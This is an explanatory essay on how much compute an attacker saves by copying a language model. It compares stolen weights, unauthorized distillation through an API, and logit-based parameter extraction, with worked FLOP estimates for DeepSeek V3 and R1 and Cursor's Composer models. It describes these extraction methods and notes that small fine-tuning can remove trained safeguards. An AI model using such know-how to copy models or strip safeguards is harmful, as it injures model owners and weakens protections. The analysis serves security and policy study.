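# Copying AI Models by Distillation or Stolen Weights: How Much Compute the Attacker Saves

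## Three ways to copy a language model

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The logits depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

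Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model goes through trillions of tokens of text, predicting each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue a document in almost any style but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. This stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset, such as questions with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely.

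Most of the computing goes into pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a breakdown in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024): 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which is less than 0.2 percent of the total. On 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, the pretraining took a little under two months. Post-training can weigh more than that. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with 32 billion weights, gives it about nine days, because the developers ran each stage several times in search of good settings. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the whole job at roughly 1.376 million hours on 1,024 H100 chips, which works out at 56 days. (Chips differ in speed, so comparisons between models usually count FLOP instead of hours. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as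 a single addition or multiplication.)

### Taking the weights

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each or about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. A connection that moves one gigabit per second can transfer the smaller file in an hour and a half and the larger one in three hours. Training the model took two months on 2,048 chips, and an attacker who copies the weights repeats none of that computation.

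DeepSeek has published this file, which makes V3 an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, an interface through which programs send questions and receive answers. A thief who copied those weights would get the model without paying to train it. In a report on securing weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes.

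Someone who steals the weights gets the entire model and can read its full reasoning trace, the working that many models write out before an answer and that providers often hide or summarize. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

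A stolen weights file contains no training data, no training code and no later versions of the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish having one model, which a thief can use and fine-tune immediately, from knowing how to build its successors. The two overlap somewhat because, as they concede in a footnote, weights also reveal some of the techniques behind them. But a thief who wants the next model will usually have to steal again or pay for training.

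### Training a student on the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three Google researchers who wanted to shrink their own models. The most accurate system was often a group of large networks whose predictions they averaged, but running the group for millions of users took too much compute, so they trained one small network to imitate it. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the method. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists "model compression" and "mimicking models" among the older names for related work.

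Against a language model behind an API, the procedure runs as follows, in the account of Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*:

1. The copier assembles questions that cover the abilities it wants, say mathematics or programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. A request together with its reply is one exchange, the unit in which companies report copying campaigns.
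3. It trains the student to give the teacher's reply, or something close to it, to each question.

If M is the teacher and M′ is the student, training adjusts M′ to minimize the sum of L(M′(x), M(x)) over all the questions x, where L measures how much two replies differ. The student can start from random weights or from an existing pretrained model. In the second case, the training is ordinary fine-tuning and takes a small fraction of the compute that pretraining would.

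The copier ends up with a model that behaves somewhat like the teacher on the kinds of questions the copier asked. The copier doesn't get the teacher's weights, data or code, and usually doesn't get the teacher's reasoning traces either. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes these traces as a prime target for copiers because they reflect how a model reasons its way to an answer, and adds that companies typically obscure them. When the teacher's owner releases a better version, the copier has to collect answers again. The copier's costs include the teacher's answers, the compute for training the student and, unless someone else has supplied a base model, the student's pretraining. The brief also notes that the student's quality depends partly on how many answers the copier can obtain and how much compute it has to train on them.

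### Logits and text

A student model can learn more from each answer if the teacher's owner exposes the logits, which are scores for every token the teacher could have produced at each step. With a vocabulary the size of DeepSeek-V3's, the student receives 129,280 scores per step, rather than just the one token it would receive from text alone.

Most of those numbers say very little, but the rest are worth having. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier looking at a photograph of a BMW: it assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two mistakes carries information about how the classifier generalizes. To bring out such small differences they divided the logits z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

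q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature T flattens the distribution, giving unlikely tokens noticeably more probability. The student then minimizes −Σ p_i log q_i, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's, both at the same temperature. If the student has only the teacher's text, p is 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for all others, so the sum reduces to −log q for that token.

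Their test on handwritten digits shows how much this can matter. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. When the researchers trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities as well, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one value that had made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, a digit it had never seen. It had picked up the shape from the teacher's scores for other digits, some of which look a bit like a 3. (This is a task with ten possible answers, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, though the mechanism does.)

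An outside copier rarely sees a model's full probability distribution over next tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits, though some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens. A copier can recover some of the distribution by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes back, but it pays for every repetition. Developers who distill their own models can see the full distribution, so their results are an optimistic guide to what an outsider could achieve through an API.

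AI developers routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series into V3 during post-training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and mentions that leading developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. The dispute is over unauthorized distillation, which means distilling a commercial model against its owner's terms, though the computation may be exactly the same as in authorized distillation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that each of the methods it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

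### Calculating parameters from the answers

Researchers use "model extraction" for any attempt to reproduce a model, or parts of it, by querying it. The term covers both distillation through an API and attacks that treat the model's answers as equations and solve for the weights.

Carlini and colleagues did this for the last layer of several language models. That layer takes a list of h internal numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one logit per token in the vocabulary. Since h is much smaller than the vocabulary, after slightly more than h different queries, every new set of logits is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find h by counting the independent sets, and can compute W from those sets up to a linear transformation that the attacker can't determine.

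This route currently saves almost no compute, because the copier ends up with only a fragment of the model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models on which the researchers checked their method, h is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so W contains about 262 million numbers, or 0.4 percent of the model. The model's width can be read from this fragment and is a clue to its total size, but the fragment can't be used to answer questions because all the other layers are missing. The copier also lacks the data and the code, and would still have to train a model to get a working one. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

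### Matching behaviour and matching performance

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to judge a copy of a model, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the probability that the copy correctly answers a question from the task. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. A functionally equivalent copy has the highest possible fidelity because it agrees with the original on every possible input.

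Accuracy and fidelity are different goals whenever the original makes mistakes. If a teacher gets 90 questions out of 100 right and a student gets 95 right, the student is more accurate, but the two can agree on at most 95 answers because the student is right on at least five questions that the teacher got wrong. Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy the easiest of the goals because the copier doesn't have to reproduce the original's errors. A company that wants a competing product will normally care about accuracy, which for language models usually means scores on benchmark tests. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants a copy for practicing attacks on the original.

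The compute saved also depends on whether the attacker wants fidelity or accuracy. A stolen file has perfect fidelity and takes only a download, whereas independent training would probably never reach it, because a separately trained network makes different mistakes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker was assumed to have all of the original's training data and settings, and the copy still agreed with the original on at most 93.4 percent of inputs. It makes little sense to ask how much compute an attacker saved on perfect fidelity if compute alone wouldn't have produced it. The saving is easier to estimate for accuracy, because different companies do reach similar scores by separate training, and the compute they used provides at least a baseline for comparison.

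### The price of the alternative

The compute saving is the compute a copier would need to reach a given capability independently, minus the compute it uses to reach it by copying. The second amount can mostly be counted directly, but the first depends on a guess about what the copier would have done otherwise, so estimates of it can be badly wrong.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that they knew of no earlier work that had formally defined success for an attacker who is after accuracy. They proposed that a successful attack should cost less than developing a model, counting the costs of data collection, labelling and training. By that standard, they found that attackers often save little, because they already need good data to ask the model useful questions. Their experiments used classifiers far simpler than today's language models, so the finding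 may not carry over, but their way of counting costs still applies to language models.

Claims about the savings are often vague. Anthropic writes that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at "a fraction of the cost" of independent development, and RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* also refers to a fraction of the original cost. Neither gives a number, and both compare the cost of copying with the cost of building the capability from scratch.

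Few copiers today would otherwise have to train a model from scratch. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight base model on a commercial model's answers skips pretraining, which made up more than 95 percent of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, but it does so because the base model is free to download, not because it has the answers. The answers save only the additional work that the company would otherwise need to bring the same base model up to the same level. Similarly, if a stolen model is only slightly better than one that anybody can download, the thief saves only the cost of closing that gap. This may be far less than the owner's training bill, though the last stretch of improvement can also be the expensive part.

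## Calculating the compute an attacker saves

Two rules of thumb are enough for a first estimate of the compute needed to build a model and the compute an attacker needs to copy it. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about 2 × N FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

Both rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, who counted the operations in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. For each token, the network multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight, or 2N per token. Answering questions takes little computation beyond this. Training also requires working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which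 takes about twice as much computation, or another 4N per token. The total is 6N per training token and 6ND for the whole run. Researchers still use the factor of 6, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of forecasting how models improve with scale.

The rules leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small when a twelfth of the text length is well below the model's width, the number of internal values it keeps for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and saw at most about 4,000 tokens at a time in pretraining, so the omission matters little in pretraining. On a text of 128,000 tokens, the most V3 can handle, the missing term would be larger than 2N. The rules are also rough for small models, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani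 and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Apple, added correction terms.

### Why only active weights count

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but its N is 37 billion because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 58 of the model's 61 layers have 257 experts each. One of these experts processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and passes the token to the best eight.

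*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the sizes layer by layer. An expert has about 44 million weights and a whole layer has about 11.5 billion, of which a single token uses about 585 million. Across all the layers, plus the tables that convert between tokens and internal numbers, a token uses roughly 37 billion weights. The weights in the idle experts aren't multiplied for that token, so they add nothing to the FLOP count.

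### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million chip-hours provide a check on this. Dividing the total by that time gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, gives the chip's peak as 989 trillion at 16-bit precision. V3's chips therefore ran at about 35 percent of that peak, which is believable for a large training run. (V3 did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is higher, so the percentage is lower.) With N at 671 billion, each chip would have needed to do about 6,200 trillion FLOP per second, several times more than the hardware can manage.

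The same two rules give the cost of whatever an attacker might do with a model of this size:

| Activity | Rule | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 6ND | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6ND | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% (1 part in 14,800) |
| Training on 100 billion tokens of another model's answers | 6ND | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.7% |
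| Generating 1 trillion tokens | 2ND | 7.4 × 10²² | 2.3% |

DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take 180 chip-hours, or $360 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes. Training on 100 billion tokens would take 18,000 chip-hours and cost $36,000. A smaller or less well-tuned cluster would be less efficient, but even with a tenfold loss of efficiency, both jobs would cost far less than pretraining.

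Generating text takes a third as much compute per token as training on it, but a thief will usually generate far more tokens than they fine-tune on. If they fine-tune the stolen model on a billion tokens, running it on three billion tokens takes as much compute as the fine-tuning, and running it on a trillion takes more than 300 times as much. Running it on about 44 trillion tokens would take as much compute as all of pretraining. This doesn't reduce the compute saving, because a company that had trained the same model itself would need as much compute to run it, but it does limit what a thief with few chips can do with the model.

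Copying a model by stealing its weights therefore takes almost no compute, and the thief saves close to the full 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus whatever the owner used for post-training. The saving is smaller if the thief could have reached the same capability with less compute than the owner used. LLaMA 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3's base model outscored it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. If Meta had kept its weights private and someone had stolen them in early 2025, the theft would have saved 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with training by Meta's method, but only 3.3 × 10²⁴ compared with training by DeepSeek's, and none compared with downloading V3.

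### What the copier of answers pays

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, split the cost of distillation into two parts:

Teacher inference = 2 × N_teacher × D

Student training = 6 × N_student × D

Here D is the number of tokens in the teacher's answers. If both models are the size of V3 and D is 100 billion, the teacher uses 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to write the answers and the student uses 2.2 × 10²² to learn from them. Busbridge and colleagues add a third part, the teacher's own pretraining, and find that if the same compute budget has to cover all three, it's better to train a single student directly on ordinary text. So distillation saves a copier compute only because somebody else has already trained the teacher. How much it saves in that case has to be measured by experiment.

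With an API, the teacher runs on the owner's chips and the copier pays per token, so a count of the copier's own FLOP leaves out the teacher inference. The API fees can easily exceed the cost of training the student. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $1 million, compared with the $36,000 of chip time for training on them.

It's also easy to apply these formulas correctly and still get the wrong saving. Wani and colleagues calculate that training an 8-billion-weight student on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model takes 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so they conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient. Two of their inputs are doubtful. They count all 685 billion of the teacher's weights, although only about 37 billion are active,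 and they assume 750 tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates around 5,000. These errors mostly cancel out, and correcting both gives about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the distillation.

The bigger problem is that the student was trained from the pretrained Qwen3-8B base model. That pretraining should be counted for both models, and the distilled model then takes slightly more compute than the ordinary one. The factor of 2,000 shows that the distillation step uses far less compute than pretraining, which is true of nearly any fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure the compute saved.

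A copier that pretrains its own base model of V3's size needs the full 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus the compute for the 100 billion tokens of answers. Starting from open weights avoids the pretraining compute, whether or not the copier has the answers. The answers can replace some of the post-training, some of the data and some of the experiments that would otherwise fail.

How much post-training compute a copier saves depends heavily on whose post-training it would otherwise have had to match. DeepSeek reports using only 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, whereas training on 100 billion tokens of answers would take 18,000. A copier that trained on that many answers would therefore use more compute than V3's post-training did. But V3's post-training took so little compute partly because it was itself a distillation from R1, and the 5,000 hours exclude the compute used to train R1.

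Post-training a reasoning model can take much more compute. In its estimate of OpenAI's training costs, Epoch AI assumed that post-training the o-series reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute. For a base model like V3, that would be 3.3 × 10²² to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If 100 billion tokens of answers could replace all of that post-training, the copier would save between 0.3 and 29 percent of the compute of a pretraining run.

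An attacker probably can't reach the top of that range. Epoch AI argues that a company can't get reasoning ability across many kinds of task from copied answers alone and still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The example's size of 100 billion tokens seems reasonable because it is Epoch's guess, in the same article, at how much the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected from Claude, based on an alleged 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each.

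### Experiments behind the final run

The 6ND rule covers only one successful training run. Before that run, a developer will have tested ideas on smaller models, generated training data with existing models and trained some models it never released. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial runs from its disputed figure of $5.6 million for V3.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of this work three companies do. They took OpenAI's spending from press reports, and that of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents both had to publish before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They then estimated the FLOP in the final training run of each released model and converted it to dollars, using a range of rental prices for the chips and a range of assumptions about how busy they were.

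| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share that went to final training runs | Total per dollar of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

All three spent most of the money on something other than the runs that produced released models. Someone who steals the weights benefits from the successful experiments without paying for them or for the failed ones, so the thief saves more than the cost of the final run. If DeepSeek had spent in the same proportions, V3's full cost would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

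Multiplying the compute of every final run by four or ten, though, would overstate the thief's saving. The research budget also covers basic research, other products and models that are still years away. An independent developer wouldn't have to repeat every failure, since some of what the leading companies learn gets out through publications and rumours. The percentages are also shares of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the experiments' share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the money.

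The extra saving is harder to estimate for a developer that copies a model's answers. Imitators should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Even MiniMax spent more than three quarters of its research compute on work other than final runs, so it still had many experiments to do, whatever it learned from rivals.

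Three companies can't settle the matter, particularly as the individual figures are so uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5, and MiniMax no longer stands out from Z.ai. (This adjustment goes a bit too far, because it leaves the experiments for Hailuo in the total.)

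The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents from September 2024 that journalists had seen, in which the last quarter of the year was still a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. It assumed two, which raised a reported $1 billion to $2 billion.

The share may also change quickly at a single company. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's filing to go public doesn't provide a fourth data point because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it doesn't disclose how the company divides its compute between training, research and serving customers. At least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic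 spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use together, but the amount spent on final runs can't be separated out.

### Costs outside the FLOP count

Staff is the easiest of the missing costs to measure. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, about 15 percent of its expenses, and that Z.ai spent $72 million in the first half of the year, about 23 percent. A thief doesn't have to pay the researchers who designed the stolen model but does need engineers who can get it running. An attacker who distills a model needs people who can train models.

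The formula leaves out the work of collecting, cleaning and sometimes licensing the D tokens. A developer that trains on 14.8 trillion tokens has to do a lot of this work before training starts. The thief skips all of it, while the copier skips some but may still need good data to ask useful questions.

The FLOP figures don't measure how much memory the attacker needs. An attacker could easily afford 180 chip-hours and still lack a suitable cluster. An idle expert does no computation for the current token but may be needed for the next one, so all 1.3 terabytes of weights (at 16 bits each) have to stay in memory. Holding them takes about sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory, because the training algorithm stores several additional numbers for each weight.

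The time saved may be worth more to an attacker than the compute. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival kept improving. With 2,048 chips like DeepSeek's, training an existing base model on 100 billion tokens of the rival model's answers would take about nine hours, though collecting the answers could take much longer. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model within hours of downloading it.

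## Experiments with the weights in hand

No one who has stolen a language model has published how much compute they needed to put it to use. The closest evidence comes from companies that lawfully continue training weights they own or have downloaded. This evidence applies to stolen weights because fine-tuning a stolen copy of V3 on a billion tokens would take as many operations as fine-tuning a downloaded one.

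Lawful developers usually have advantages over a thief, such as the original training code and data, staff who know the model, software that already runs it, and the freedom to rent chips openly. A thief would therefore probably spend more than they do on the same work, but may also need to do less of it. A company without a leading model of its own has to start from published weights, whereas a thief might take a better, finished model and use it as it is, if nothing ties the file to its owner's hardware.

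### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, by training V3's base model further. The cost came out only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the breakdown:

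| Step | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is 5.3 percent of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for V3. With that much compute, the model improved greatly at some tasks. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, V3 scored 39.2 percent and R1 scored 79.8. The rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1,134 to 2,029. Factual knowledge improved much less, from 24.9 to 30.1 percent on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The V3 in this comparison is the finished assistant, which had already learned from R1-series models in post-training, so the gap between the base model and R1 was probably wider.

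Most of R1's own 41,000 chip-hours probably went into reinforcement learning. The main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained on it two or three times. At the speed of V3's pretraining, that would take only 1,500 to 2,300 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning is slower because the model must generate many long attempts at each problem before its weights can be updated.

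Writing those attempts also leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At 5 to 20 percent, 147,000 chip-hours is 2.6 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.8 to 3.2 percent of V3's pretraining. R1's share is therefore probably smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours.

DeepSeek counted these hours itself. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand", so that others can verify and improve the algorithms, but this isn't an audit of the chip time. An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) comes close to DeepSeek's chip-hours for V3, but it doesn't test the R1 figure, which depends on the number and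 length of the model's attempts.

If V3's base model had been private and someone had stolen it, the theft would have saved about 95 percent of the chip-hours needed to produce R1. The thief would still have needed a training recipe that DeepSeek had not yet published. DeepSeek worked on that recipe with a model of 30 billion weights before scaling up, and the table does not include those experiments.

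Training for a single skill can be cheaper still. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepScaleR, which applied reinforcement learning to a small DeepSeek model, took 3,800 A100 chip-hours and cost about $4,500. The price also depends heavily on the method. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports that training an agent to research questions and write up the answers cost about $1,700, while DR Tulu, an earlier agent with almost the same average score, cost over $30,000. A thief who steals a base model may therefore be able to add some skills for far less than the owner paid. Small fine-tuning runs can also remove the safeguards that the owner trained into the model.

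### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, put far more compute into another company's weights. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a programming model that it had trained from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor didn't mention Kimi at the launch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection became public only after Kimi employees examined the model. Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor was using Kimi under "an authorized commercial partnership".

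The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor first continued pretraining on a mixture dominated by code, then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks in environments that closely imitated real Cursor sessions. Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, wrote in a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026) that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. Cursor trained the next version from the same Kimi checkpoint and released it in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts Cursor's own share of the compute for that version at 85 percent.

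| Finished model | Starting model | Compute in the starting model | Compute added later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | V3 | 95% (of chip-hours) | 5% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 25% | about 75% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 85% |

On these figures, Cursor spent about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had spent on the starting model, and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5. Both shares come from Cursor, which had just been criticized for hiding its use of Kimi and had an obvious reason to stress its own contribution. They also combine continued pretraining with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much compute went into reinforcement learning alone.

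The gain from the extra compute depends on the benchmark. On CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix reported bugs in several programming languages, Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi and 73.7 for Composer 2. But Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi, its own model. If that is the fairer number, quadrupling the total compute added less than one point.

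If Kimi had been private, someone who stole it would have nearly matched Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, by Moonshot's figure, for a quarter of the compute. On the kind of work Cursor's customers do, the thief would have been 25 points behind. How much compute a stolen base model saves therefore depends on what the thief wants to use it for.

Catching up would take other infrastructure as well as chips. For Composer 2, Cursor ran reinforcement learning on AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Its system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster, each with a complete programming environment. Cursor also kept a duplicate of its product's servers running so that the model could practice with the real tools, and an outside firm, Fireworks AI, ran the model while it attempted the tasks. A thief with only the base model would have to build or rent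 something similar to add comparable skills, but one who had the finished model could skip all of this.

### Stealing a base model or a finished one

As reinforcement learning takes up more of the total compute, stealing only the base model saves a smaller share of it. DeepSeek used so little for R1 that even ten times as much post-training would have made up only about 35 percent of the combined chip-hours. A hundred times as much would have made up 84 percent, close to the share that Cursor reports for Composer 2.5. A thief who took only the base model would then save 16 percent of the chip-hours behind the finished product, instead of 95 percent.

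Large developers seem to have moved in this direction. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. The claim does not come from OpenAI, but if it is right, a thief who took GPT-4o's base model in 2024 would have had the base model of GPT-5 without any of the later improvements.

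Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning contributes. Some think it mostly makes a model more reliable at choosing good solutions that the base model could already find occasionally. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning: It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* takes this view. If it's right, the base model already has most of the skills, and a thief may be able to bring them out with a small training run. But if reinforcement learning creates new abilities and needs a lot of compute to do it, the finished model has abilities that the thief can't recreate with a small run.

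One way to test this is to let the model attempt each task K times and count a success if any attempt works. If training only makes the model more consistent, its average score should rise while this "best of K" score stays flat. Cursor found that both scores rose throughout Composer 2's reinforcement learning, on tasks kept out of training. That is evidence against the selection view for long programming tasks, although it comes from one company and one run. Successes that took little compute, such as DeepScaleR, fit the selection view better. The selection view and its alternative could easily each be right about different tasks.

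The returns on this compute are also disputed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarizes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute on each answer. Epoch AI replies that data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. If Ord is right, stealing a finished model saves a lot of compute, because an independent developer would need much of it to gain the last few points of performance. But a thief with a slightly weaker model could close part of the gap by letting it reason for longer, which would take extra compute on every question.

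A developer with a good starting model may still need to pretrain its next one from scratch. Cursor's technical report describes Composer 2 as probably smaller than rival private models of similar ability. The company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, and Kimi's weights save none of the compute needed to pretrain it.

### Making a smaller model from a larger one

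A thief may also want a different model from the stolen one, typically a smaller one that runs on fewer chips. With the weights, the thief can distill from the model's full output probabilities on any text, which an API customer can rarely do. The thief can also prune the network by deleting the parts that contribute least, then train the rest to match the original's outputs.

Nvidia combined pruning and distillation in its Minitron models in 2024. Busbridge and colleagues list Minitron, Google's Gemma and Gemini, and Apple's AFM among the model families in which distillation during pretraining gave better results than ordinary pretraining. They also cite a 2024 study that found the opposite.

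*LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, May 2026) describes Apertus-v1.1, a more recent family with enough published figures to check the saving. Its three models have about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights. Their teacher was Apertus 8B, a fully open model from a Swiss project. The teacher had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the students trained on 1.7 trillion.

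The researchers ran all 1.7 trillion tokens through the teacher, which scored about 131,000 possible next tokens at every position. They stored the probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at each position, which still took up 1.5 million gigabytes after compression. They then trained each student mostly to match these probabilities, giving the actual next token a weight of 10 percent. Storing the teacher's output meant they needed to compute it only once for all three students.

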